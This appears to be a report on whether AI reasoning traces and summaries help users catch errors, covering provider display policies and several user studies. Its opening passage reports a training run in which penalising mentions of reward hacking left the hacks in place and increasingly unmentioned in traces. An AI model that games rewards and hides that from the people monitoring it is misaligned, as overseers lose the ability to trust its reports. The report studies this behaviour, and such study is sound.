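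Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the trace did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

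Google's result concerns shortcuts, so it doesn't show that training hides ordinary errors. A trace can mention a shortcut because the shortcut is part of the plan, and the penalty made it more rewarding to leave such plans unmentioned. A misread number normally appears in the trace as correct from the start, so there is nothing to conceal.

Google's run does show that a penalty on wording can remove a sign and leave the behaviour in place. Training could remove hedges and backtracks in the same way if a developer rewarded traces for sounding confident or tidy, though Google's run did not test this. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping to one language because readers preferred it, so such a reward is plausible.

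The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves less text in which an error could show.

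## What users are shown: full traces, summaries or the answer alone

Readers can use only the signs of error that a product displays. As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer only summaries of their models' traces, while DeepSeek still provides the full text.

### What the providers display

Many people use these models through apps that other companies build, and the model's provider determines what those developers can show. OpenAI tells developers that it does not expose the raw reasoning. They can request a summary but get none by default. They do get an exact count of the reasoning tokens, which can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Google has much the same arrangement for Gemini.

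According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. Newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, return a summary only if the developer requests one. Several recent models may also refuse when asked to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes the opposite approach, in which the model reasons by default and the developer receives the whole trace along with the answer. The more recent Chinese version of the guide, *思考模式*, describes the same approach.

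| Provider | Reasoning text that developers can get | On by default? | Length of the full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summary | No | Exact token count |
| Anthropic | Summary | Not on newer models | Part of the billed total |
| Google | Summary | No | Exact token count |
| DeepSeek | Full trace | Yes | Visible in the text |

Anthropic's chat app shows a timer while Claude is reasoning and a "Thinking" section above the answer. Users who click the section see a summary of the reasoning (Anthropic, *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*). ChatGPT also tends to put its reasoning text in a drop-down (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026, *Explaining Too Much?*). Users who don't open these sections see little more than the answer.

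These displays can change quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models that followed returned summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. A user reports in *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that summaries disappeared from the company's coding tool on 9 July 2026, although developers could still get them directly. Users may not know whether they are seeing the full reasoning or a summary. In 2025, Google told users of a developer console that they could view "the full thinking process", then described the same text as a summary.

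The companies' reasons for withholding traces have little to do with whether readers can spot errors. Anthropic says summaries prevent misuse. When it introduced visible reasoning, it worried that malicious users could study the text to find ways around Claude's safeguards. OpenAI also restricts how developers can reuse stored reasoning, partly to prevent distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's output.

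Even so, Anthropic tells users that reading a summary can help them verify how Claude reached its conclusion, and Google suggests that developers analyse summaries carefully when a response isn't what they expected.

### Which cues a summary removes

A full trace shows users its length, hedges and backtracking. A summary can change all three because it is new text, written in Anthropic's case by a different model.

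Length is the warning sign that summaries lose most easily. OpenAI's sample summary for the question "What is the capital of France?" runs to more than 70 words, while Anthropic's sample for finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is a few short lines of arithmetic. A reader judging by length would conclude that the question about France was harder to answer. These are only illustrations from documentation, but they show how much a summary's length can depend on its style.

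The sample about France also includes the remark that it "might be nice" to add a hint of Parisian charm. Word lists can wrongly count this kind of hedge as a sign of uncertainty, even though the remark casts no doubt on the answer.

An accurate summary can leave out backtracks. In the earlier example of a price that falls 20% and then rises 20%, suppose the trace switches between "no change" and "4% lower" for several pages before settling on "no change". A fair summary might read, "Compared the two percentages and found that they cancel out." This omits the repeated reversals, which would have been a reason for doubt. But a reader who knows some arithmetic could spot the mistake faster in that sentence than in several pages of working, so a summary that keeps the main steps can still help people who are able to check them.

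| Cue | Full trace | Summary | Timer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the working | Visible | Mostly lost | Rough idea |
| Hedges | Visible | Some survive, possibly reworded | Lost |
| Backtracks | Visible | Often lost | Lost |
| Steps to check | All that the model wrote | Main ones, at best | None |

Summaries preserve some signs of doubt. In the *SELFDOUBT* tests, the ratio of hedging to checking phrases still predicted errors when only summaries were available. But hedges were far more common in Gemini's summaries than in Claude's. That could reflect the models' reasoning or just how the summaries were written, and an outsider can't tell which.

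A missing or incomplete summary is also ambiguous. According to Google's Japanese-language guide *Gemini の思考*, Gemini's summary can be empty because of the developer's settings or because the model did too little reasoning. In the Claude app, a summary sometimes breaks off with a message that the rest is unavailable. Anthropic says this happens when its safety systems detect potentially harmful material, so it isn't a sign that the answer is wrong.

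A timer restores some information about a trace's length, since longer traces take longer to write. But the time also depends on the model's speed and on whether it stops to search the web. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October 2026, GPT-6 can begin its answer while it is still reasoning. This has made the wait in ChatGPT harder to interpret, because the delay before the first words may cover only part of the reasoning.

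Users can also change how long a model normally reasons. Claude's app has an effort setting that runs from low to max on some models, and higher effort means more reasoning. A wait that would be unusual at low effort may be routine at max, so the baseline a user needs depends on the setting as well as the model and the type of question.

A developer with an exact token count could build an automatic warning about unusually long traces without showing users any of the text.

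Showing the full trace also has drawbacks. Armin Ronacher, a software developer, laments that companies usually hide traces, but he finds those of downloadable models long and confusing. He thinks this is probably a good reason to keep them separate from what users normally see.

### An experiment with three displays

Fernandes and colleagues tested what happens when people work with the answer alone, a full trace or a summary. They analysed results from 559 English speakers in the United States. Each participant worked on ten logical reasoning problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI chat next to the problem.

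One group of 187 participants saw only the AI's answers. Another group of 183 saw the full trace and could then press a button to reveal the answer. The remaining 189 saw a summary followed by the answer. All participants had to consult the AI at least once on every problem, but they could ask it more questions and submit any answer they liked. They rated their confidence after each problem, and at the end they estimated how many of the ten they had solved.

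The researchers chose problems on which the AI was right five times out of ten. Someone who copied every answer would therefore score about 5, and doing much better would require catching some of the AI's mistakes.

| Average result | Answer alone | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems they thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
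| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

Seeing the summary made almost no difference to scores. The full-trace group solved 0.72 fewer problems on average than the answer-only group. This difference is about half a standard deviation and is very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers had predicted that both summaries and full traces would improve scores.

All three groups scored higher than the AI's 5, so participants contributed something beyond the AI's answers. The paper's discussion describes the full-trace group as level with the AI, but in its results that group's 5.46 was significantly higher. No group worked without the AI, so the experiment can't show whether using it was better than working alone.

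Average trust was about 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale with either form of trace than with the answer alone, a small but statistically significant difference. After reading the AI's reasoning, participants rated their confidence in its answer at an average of 78 out of 100 with the full trace and 77 with the summary, though the AI was right half the time.

Participants in every group thought they had solved about eight problems. The full-trace group overestimated more because it solved fewer. Its overestimate was significantly larger than the answer-only group's, while the summary group's was not clearly different from either. Within each group, people's estimates barely correlated with their scores (about 0.1 or less). Participants who said they planned and monitored their thinking carefully while using AI tended to overestimate slightly more.

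Participants rated their workload about the same in all three groups, even though the average session lasted 43 minutes with the answer alone, 51 with full traces and 59 with summaries. The groups shown full traces or summaries had more questions to answer about each problem, which explains some of the extra time.

### Confidence in right and wrong answers

The confidence ratings show whether participants could tell which of their own answers were right. That is a different skill from accepting the AI's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones, which scores alone can't measure.

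| Average result | Answer alone | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 80.7% | 81.1% | 83.3% |
| Extra confidence when right | 6.5 points | 4.7 points | 6.2 points |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.586 | 0.562 | 0.587 |
| Calibration score | 0.189 | 0.265 | 0.222 |
| Brier score | 0.289 | 0.342 | 0.296 |

Participants were only about five or six points more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The AUROC of their confidence in their own answers was below 0.6 in every group, only slightly better than chance. Neither measure differed significantly between displays, so seeing the AI's reasoning did not help people recognise their own mistakes.

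The calibration score is average confidence minus the share of answers that were right. The answer-only group scored 0.807 − 0.618 = 0.189, or about 19 percentage points of overconfidence. The full-trace group was significantly more overconfident, at 26.5 points. The summary group fell in between and did not differ reliably from either.

The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Each answer counts as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is the average squared difference between that number and the stated confidence, so lower is better. Someone who is 80% confident gets (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 for a right answer and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, or 16 times as much, for a wrong one.

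Someone who gave 50% every time would have a Brier score of 0.25. All three groups did worse than that on average, and the full-trace group did significantly worse than the other two. Most of this gap again comes from the full-trace group's lower accuracy. A person who was 81% confident in every answer would score about 0.27 with the answer-only group's accuracy and 0.32 with the full-trace group's. That difference of 0.05 is nearly as large as the one the researchers found. People shown full traces solved fewer problems but remained about as confident.

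### Why the full-trace group did worse

The full-trace group also used a different model, so the length of the traces may not be to blame for its results. GPT-5, which answered for the other two groups, does not reveal its traces, so the researchers used OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-20b for this one. They kept only problems on which the two models performed equally well, but models with the same number of right answers can still differ in how convincing their mistakes are or how well they handle follow-up questions.

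The button is a second difference. The researchers wanted participants to think for themselves before they saw the AI's answer, and they argue that this should have helped the full-trace group. If so, the harm from full traces would be larger than the measured harm. That's plausible, but the button could also have hurt the group. A trace normally works towards a conclusion, so participants might have adopted the AI's view before reaching the button. Those who didn't press it had to work out the AI's answer from the trace.

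Going by participants' own descriptions, 35% of the full-trace group mostly took their answers from the AI, compared with 28% of the summary group. About 21% of the full-trace group worked out their own answer and compared it with the AI's reasoning, compared with 29% of the summary group. These differences are modest, but they fit the full-trace group's score being closer to the AI's own 5. Another 10% of the full-trace group found the trace a burden. One participant called the responses "so incredibly long", and another asked the AI to shorten them.

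The fairest comparison is between the summary and the answer alone, because both groups used GPT-5 and neither had to press a button. The group shown the summary had slightly higher trust but did not score better. To isolate the effect of length, an experiment would need to use one model and show some people its full traces and others summaries of those traces. Fernandes and colleagues propose such an experiment. The study by Palod and colleagues comes close, since its summaries were based on the same R1 traces that other participants read in full.

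The setting also differs from everyday use. Participants had to consult the AI, and the trace groups saw its reasoning without opening anything. In products that put the reasoning behind a click, some users will never read it. The AI was right only 50% of the time, and extra trust does less harm when an AI is usually right.

### When pleasant text feels like understanding

Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people overestimate their performance partly because of fluency, the ease with which they take in a text. Readers who follow an argument easily may mistake that ease for their own understanding of the problem, or the AI's competence for theirs. One participant in the full-trace group wrote that the AI "guided me step by step" and made them more confident of choosing the right answer.

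Their evidence comes from a questionnaire on how interesting, exciting and novel the AI was to use, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 0.73 with the answer alone and about 1.3 with either form of trace. The researchers then estimated how much of the overestimation might run through this appeal:

1. Either form of trace raised appeal by about 0.45 standard deviations.
2. Among people with the same display and the same level of trust, an extra standard deviation of appeal went with an overestimate 0.15 standard deviations larger.
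3. Multiplying the two gives about 0.07 standard deviations, or roughly 0.14 of a problem.

Trust had no significant effect once the analysis included appeal. The two are hard to separate, though, because people who found the AI appealing also tended to trust it (correlation 0.65). When the researchers left appeal out, trust appeared to explain part of the full-trace group's overestimate.

The effect is also small. The full-trace group overestimated by 0.70 problems more than the answer-only group, and appeal accounts for only about a fifth of that difference. The analysis also doesn't establish whether the appeal or the overestimation came first. Participants rated the AI after finishing all ten problems, so those who believed they had done well may have rated it higher for that reason.

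A bigger difficulty for the idea that pleasant text feels like understanding is that the traces did not raise people's estimates of how many problems they had solved, which averaged 7.92 with the answer alone and 7.91 with the full trace. Fluent text might have kept the full-trace group from noticing that it was doing worse, but people who saw no trace were also very poor at judging their own scores, so the failure to notice doesn't need a special explanation.

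The questionnaire is also an imperfect measure of fluency. Interest and novelty are not the same as ease of reading, and some participants found the full traces hard to read. Ratings of clarity and ease of use are probably closer to fluency, and the full trace, but not the summary, scored significantly higher on these than the answer alone. The fluency account may still be right, since earlier research on fluent explanations supports it, but the experiment did not vary fluency itself. Fernandes and colleagues suggest doing so while keeping text length fixed.

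## Whether traces help people reject wrong answers

Fernandes and colleagues measured how many problems people solved with an AI's help. A more direct test is to count how many of the AI's right answers people accept and how many of its wrong ones.

### Earlier tests with written explanations

Researchers ran tests like this before reasoning models became common. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, half of them false. The claims came from a collection that people had written to fool one another. One group saw only the claims. Other groups also saw Wikipedia passages, a paragraph in which ChatGPT argued for its own verdict, or two ChatGPT paragraphs, one arguing for each side.

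ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people judged a claim correctly, depending on whether that verdict was right:

| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations on both sides | 73% | 56% |

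When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than chance. Showing people arguments for both sides instead removed that harm, but it also lowered accuracy when ChatGPT was right, from 87% to 73%. These readers mostly chose the side with the better argument. In about a quarter of cases, ChatGPT failed to argue for one of the sides it had been given, so both arguments reached the same verdict and people adopted that verdict.

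The one-sided explanation made readers much more willing to accept ChatGPT's verdict, whether right or wrong, but also somewhat better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. They accepted the verdict 87% of the time when it was right and 65% when it was wrong, a gap of 22 points. People who saw only the claims happened to agree with the verdict 61% and 51% of the time, a gap of 10 points. The gap was even larger with arguments on both sides (29 points) and with the Wikipedia passages (33 points).

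### Five displays and eight hard problems

Palod and colleagues ran a similar test that included real reasoning traces. They took physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges and recruited people who probably couldn't solve them. These participants were like users who can't check an answer and have only the accompanying text to go on.

There were five groups of about 25 people, and each group saw a different display:

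- the answer alone
- the answer with DeepSeek-R1's full trace
- the answer with a summary of that trace, in under 250 words
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, arguing that it was correct
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not.

Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and lost 25 cents of a two-dollar bonus for every misjudgment.

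One of the problems, an integral with four answer options, shows how different the texts were. R1's trace contains the whole calculation and includes two checks on whether a shortcut is valid. The summary skips the hardest part with the words "After performing the necessary calculations, we find". The two-sided explanation lists mistakes that someone could make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 for one piece of the integral, but doesn't claim that R1, whose answer was right, made any of them. So the case against an answer can consist of generic doubts that would apply equally to a correct one.

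These are the acceptance rates, with the gap between them as the measure of discrimination:

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers, right or wrong. In their view, the two-sided explanation was the only display that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

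The paper's own figures don't support this conclusion for traces. People who saw the trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and practically the same share of wrong ones. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was 21.0 points, about the same as the 20.8 for the two-sided explanation. Discrimination on the signal-detection scale follows the same pattern, at about 0.57 for the trace, 0.54 for the two-sided explanation and 0.16 for the answer alone. The conclusion fits the one-sided explanation a little better, since its readers accepted more wrong answers, but they accepted even more of the right ones.

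Unlike the trace, the two-sided explanation did not make people more willing to accept answers in general. Its readers accepted 57% of all answers, the same as people who saw only the answer, while trace readers accepted about 65%. The two-sided explanation had the lowest rate of accepting wrong answers, at 46.9%, so it is the better choice for someone who mainly wants to avoid that mistake. If rejecting a right answer is just as bad, neither it nor the trace is better, at least with an AI that is wrong half the time.

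### How uncertain these gaps are

The figures are also too uncertain to show that traces *are* informative. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these gaps, and each acceptance rate rests on only about 100 judgments. A rough calculation that treats the judgments as independent gives these 95% ranges:

| Comparison with the answer alone | Difference | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
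| Right answers accepted, trace | +14.6 points | +2 to +28 |
| Wrong answers accepted, trace | −0.2 points | −14 to +14 |
| Gap, trace | +14.8 points | −4 to +34 |
| Gap, two-sided explanation | +14.6 points | −5 to +34 |

The trace probably made people accept more right answers. Its effect on their acceptance of wrong answers is unclear, since the data would fit a rise or a fall of more than ten points. The improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones is large enough to matter if it is real, but it could be due to chance. The same is true of the improvement with the two-sided explanation.

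The choice of questions adds further uncertainty. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, and two of those four had wrong answers, so half of all the judgments of wrong answers were about the same two mistakes. If R1's trace for one of them was unusually convincing or muddled, that would noticeably change the result for the whole group.

Traces could plausibly help people who can't follow the science, because wrong answers tend to come with longer and more hesitant traces, and a reader can notice that without knowing any chemistry. But this experiment can't show what readers noticed. Experiments that plant errors or vary the tone of the text, such as *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), are better suited to finding that out.

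### People who found the trace unhelpful

After each judgment, participants said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer. Traces got the worst ratings, with 56.5% of responses calling them helpful, compared with 64.0% for summaries and 72.4% for two-sided explanations. One-sided explanations got the best ratings, at 83.0%, even though a different model had written them without seeing R1's reasoning.

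People who found a trace unhelpful accepted far fewer answers and judged them better. They accepted 35.6% of answers and were right in 66.7% of their judgments. People who found the trace helpful accepted 86.7% and were right in 55.8%. The published percentages fit a total of 200 judgments with the trace, and only one breakdown into right and wrong answers matches all of them:

| Reader's view of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
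|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful (113 judgments) | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) | 4 |
| Not helpful (87 judgments) | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) | 30 |

When readers felt they understood the trace, they accepted nearly every answer and could barely tell right ones from wrong ones. The trace group's ability to tell them apart came mostly from cases where the trace left readers unsatisfied. This is the experiment's best evidence for Palod and colleagues' concern, because it suggests that a reader's feeling of having understood the reasoning is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

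This experiment gives only weak support for advising users to distrust any answer whose trace they can't follow. Of the answers whose traces people rated unhelpful, 56% were wrong, compared with 45% of those whose traces they rated helpful. This difference of about 11 points could be due to chance. People also rated the trace after deciding whether the answer was right, so someone who had just rejected an answer may have called its trace unhelpful for that reason. With summaries, the difference almost disappeared (58.3% of answers were wrong when the summary was rated unhelpful and 57.0% when it was rated helpful), and with two-sided explanations it reversed (50.9% and 64.0%).

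### What readers already knew

Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. Their accuracy in judging the answer depended on this at least as much as on the display:

| Display | Knew the answer at once | Thought more time might be enough | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
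| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who knew the answer did best when they saw no reasoning. They had to give their own answer first, so they could compare it with the AI's. Any further text could only confirm what they knew or talk them out of it, and accuracy was lowest with the two longest displays. But some of these groups may have been very small. The 63.6% accuracy for traces could be 7 correct judgments out of 11, and the 61.5% for two-sided explanations could be 8 out of 13.

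Everyone else did no better than guessing when shown only the answer, since a bare answer gives someone who can't solve the problem nothing to judge. Their accuracy was higher with each kind of text. With the trace, people who could not solve the problem were right 12 points more often than with the answer alone, and those who might have solved it with more time were right 14 points more often.

The summary did well with people who knew the answer but poorly with those who thought they might be able to work it out, at 51.8%. Palod and colleagues suggest that the second group is especially vulnerable to a short, tidy account of the reasoning. That's possible, but 51.8% is above the 47.4% for the answer alone, and differences of this size between small groups are weak evidence.

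People can also miss errors in steps they are able to check. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) gave people grade-school word problems, which most adults can solve, along with an AI's worked solutions, half of which were wrong. The 43 people who saw ordinary step-by-step solutions correctly judged whether a solution was right 68% of the time, only slightly better than the trace readers did on exam questions far too hard for them. No group saw the answers alone, so the experiment can't show whether the steps helped.

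### When the reader knows something the AI does not

Users often have information that the AI lacks. For instance, a manager may have met a job candidate, while the AI has only the CV. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether showing the AI's reasoning makes people neglect such knowledge.

In one experiment, 752 people played hiring managers. A formula determined whether each candidate was a good hire. It used scores for education, experience and personality fit, and gave personality fit the most weight. Participants learned from ten past hiring decisions and then judged 40 candidates. For each candidate, they made a first decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. Participants earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision.

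For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI had information only on education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw personality fit, and Chen and colleagues told them that the AI did not have this information. The researchers set up the formula so that the AI would be more accurate than people in the first half and less accurate in the second. One group saw no reasoning, one saw a paragraph, and one saw about three paragraphs.

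| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, participant knows more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from knowing more | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Participants in all three groups sensibly agreed with the AI less once they knew more than it did, but those who saw reasoning adjusted less. In the second half, they agreed with the AI in 81–82% of cases, compared with 77% for those who saw no reasoning, and they benefited less from their extra knowledge. These differences are statistically significant but small, since four extra percentage points of agreement is less than one more decision in 20.

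The drop in benefit from 18.2 to 15.0 points is only partly a harm. Chen and colleagues measure the benefit as accuracy in the second half minus accuracy in the first. They report that reasoning made people modestly more accurate in the first half, because the AI was the better judge there and people were right to follow it. This accounts for part of the drop, and the rest comes from people using the extra knowledge less well.

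Brief and extensive reasoning had about the same effect. Chen and colleagues were surprised, because earlier research on persuasion suggests that longer arguments convince more people. But even their extensive version took only seconds to read, so the result doesn't show how people would react to a trace of several thousand words.

Participants also read a model's rewrite of Gemini's reasoning, because the researchers found the original too long for them. For the extensive version, the researchers told the model to give "THREE alternative reasons that support the final decision", written as if it were still making up its mind. For the brief version, they ruled out conclusions such as "difficult to decide". The rewriting would have removed most of the hesitation and any reasons against the decision, leaving something closer to a one-sided explanation. The experiment is good evidence that such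 text makes people slightly too willing to agree, but it doesn't test whether people would use the doubts in an unedited trace.

Together, the two experiments suggest that reasoning text is most useful to people who have little else to judge an answer by, and can hinder people who have good reasons to disagree. The exam experiment is only weak evidence that it hinders people, because so few participants knew the answers, but the hiring experiment is much larger. The lower scores that Fernandes and colleagues found with full traces would also fit this pattern, since their participants could work on the problems themselves.

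### When the AI is seldom wrong

In most of these experiments the AI was wrong about half the time. Current models do much better than that on many everyday questions. To see what this changes, suppose that a model gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and that people accept right and wrong answers at the rates that Palod and colleagues found:

| Display | Right answers rejected (of 950) | Wrong answers rejected (of 50) | Correct judgments |
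|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 376 | 23 | 60% |
| Trace | 238 | 23 | 74% |
| Summary | 323 | 25 | 65% |
| One-sided explanation | 247 | 21 | 72% |
| Two-sided explanation | 307 | 27 | 67% |

When 5% of the answers are wrong, people judge clearly more answers correctly with the trace than with the two-sided explanation, although the two were level when half the answers were wrong. Nearly all of the trace's advantage comes from people rejecting fewer right answers. They catch about the same number of errors with every display, between 21 and 27 out of 50. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would judge 95% of them correctly but catch no errors.

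The change hurts two-sided explanations most. With them, people would catch three or four more errors per 1,000 answers than with the trace, but would also reject about 70 more right answers. Two-sided explanations are therefore better than the trace only if missing an error is roughly 20 times as bad as rejecting a right answer.

In the study by Si and colleagues, switching from one-sided to two-sided explanations raised users' accuracy by 21 percentage points where ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 where ChatGPT was right. At those rates, the switch improves overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time. The same calculation for the experiment by Palod and colleagues gives a break-even point of about 64%. If a model was right more often than that, a product that argued against every answer would make its users less accurate overall, even though they would accept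 fewer wrong answers.

These calculations assume that people would accept answers at the same rates whatever the AI's record, which is unlikely. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 people watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. They could then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

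People become more willing to rely on an AI that makes fewer mistakes, but they seem to adjust only partly. Someone who judged the tool only by its record would have valued the chance at 45 cents after one error and 25 after five, a difference of 20 cents, but the actual bids differed by only six. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some may have allowed for their own mistakes. Participants also saw every failure, and a user who doesn't find out that an answer was wrong might trust the AI more than its record justifies.

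Rare errors are also easier to miss. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who searched images for a target missed a larger share of the targets when these were less common, and raised fewer false alarms. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In one case where 10% of the images contained the target, people missed more than half of the targets. Checking an AI's answers is a different task, but if the effect carries over, people would accept a larger share of both right and wrong answers from a model that is seldom wrong. Trace readers accepted 54% of wrong answers, and the share may then be higher in ordinary use.

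The comparison between displays probably carries over better than the acceptance rates, since a general rise in acceptance would affect every group. But even the comparison might not hold, because a model that is wrong 5% of the time may make subtler mistakes than one that is wrong half the time, and the same cues might not expose them.

The experiments with frequent errors apply more directly to cases that a system has already flagged as doubtful. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had an AI check 1,918 factual sentences from Gemini's answers. It judged 87.7% of them correctly, more than the people they recruited did. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of the human checkers. Sending just those 280 to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

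On those sentences, the checkers relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Seeing search results and quoted evidence, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, helped them when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. A different form of help worked best on the full set of sentences, where the AI was usually right. As the checkers got better at the task, the evidence stopped helping and displays that argued for a verdict began to harm their performance.

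*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. The model got 46 of them right. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy on those 46 questions by 17.4 points. Accuracy on the other 76 rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

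## Which signs of error readers notice

Acceptance rates show how often people reject wrong answers, but not what makes people suspicious. To find out, researchers plant errors of a known kind in a text, or change its wording, length or timing without changing the answer. Few have done this with the long traces of reasoning models. Most of the evidence comes from explanations of a paragraph or less, so it is a better guide to what readers react to than to how strongly they would react to a real trace.

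### Contradictions, inventions and omissions

*Critical or Compliant?* tested 800 people on moral judgments about images. Each person saw one picture with a short description of a situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers had GPT-4V write the reasoning and checked that it contained no errors. They left some of it alone and planted one error in the rest:

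- For an omission, they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and smoothed over the gap.
- For a contradiction, they rewrote a sentence so that it clashed with an earlier one.
- For an invented detail, they added something plausible that was in neither the picture nor the description.

Participants first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to give similar verdicts.

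| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers caught about two thirds of the contradictions and invented details, but 39.4% of the omissions. Even that figure overstates how well they noticed omissions, because it is only 24 points above the rate of false alarms, compared with more than 50 points for the other two errors. All three detection rates may also be higher than in ordinary use, where nobody asks users whether the reasoning contains an error.

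An omission is harder to notice than a contradiction because the reader has to know what should have been there, while a contradiction is visible in the text. The researchers acknowledge that some of the deleted steps may also have seemed too obvious to mention, and a reader who fills in an obvious step herself hasn't missed much.

People who missed a planted error trusted the system about as much as those who saw sound reasoning (3.12 and 3.23), while those who reported the error trusted it less (1.99). When the error was an omission, readers missed it and still rated their agreement or trust at 5 or higher in 27.5% of cases. This happened about half as often with contradictions (14.5%) and invented details (13.0%).

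Readers' failure to notice omissions matters more because omissions were also the most common error in real output from six models. An AI judge, GPT-5.2, classified those errors, and its count depends on its instructions. The researchers tested the judge with different instructions on reasoning with known errors. It found 31% of the omissions when asked to look for errors in general and 79% when given a list of the three error types, with false alarms on 20% of the sound reasoning in both cases. When told to look for missing steps, it found 90% of the omissions but flagged half of the sound reasoning. People told to look for gaps might also see gaps in sound reasoning, though the study did not test this.

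Trace summaries add to the difficulty because they leave out steps by design. When a summary skips a calculation, the reader can't tell whether the model skipped it too. A missing step is also only weak evidence that the answer is wrong. In the counting experiment by Dai and Fan, many correct answers came with no completed count.

### Working backwards from the verdict

Half of the participants in *Critical or Compliant?* saw a verdict that matched the one human annotators had given, and half saw the opposite verdict. This changed how often they reported errors in the reasoning:

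| Reasoning | Error reported, verdict right | Error reported, verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

A wrong verdict made readers 17 to 27 percentage points more likely to report a flaw in the reasoning, however sound the reasoning was. Some of these false alarms may be fair, since reasoning that reaches a wrong verdict presumably contains an error somewhere. But the pattern suggests that many readers judged the argument by whether they liked the verdict.

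Agreement depended even more on the verdict, averaging about 5.1 for right verdicts and 2.5 for wrong ones across the four kinds of reasoning. A planted contradiction lowered agreement by only 0.7.

Most people have views on moral questions, so they could judge these verdicts without reading the reasoning. A user who has an opinion about the answer will probably read the trace more critically when she disagrees, which is useful if she is right, but the trace then mostly confirms her suspicion. The trace helps her least when a wrong answer matches what she expected, because she has no reason to look closely. On a chemistry problem she can't solve, she has no answer of her own to compare and must rely on the text.

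### A contradiction in plain view

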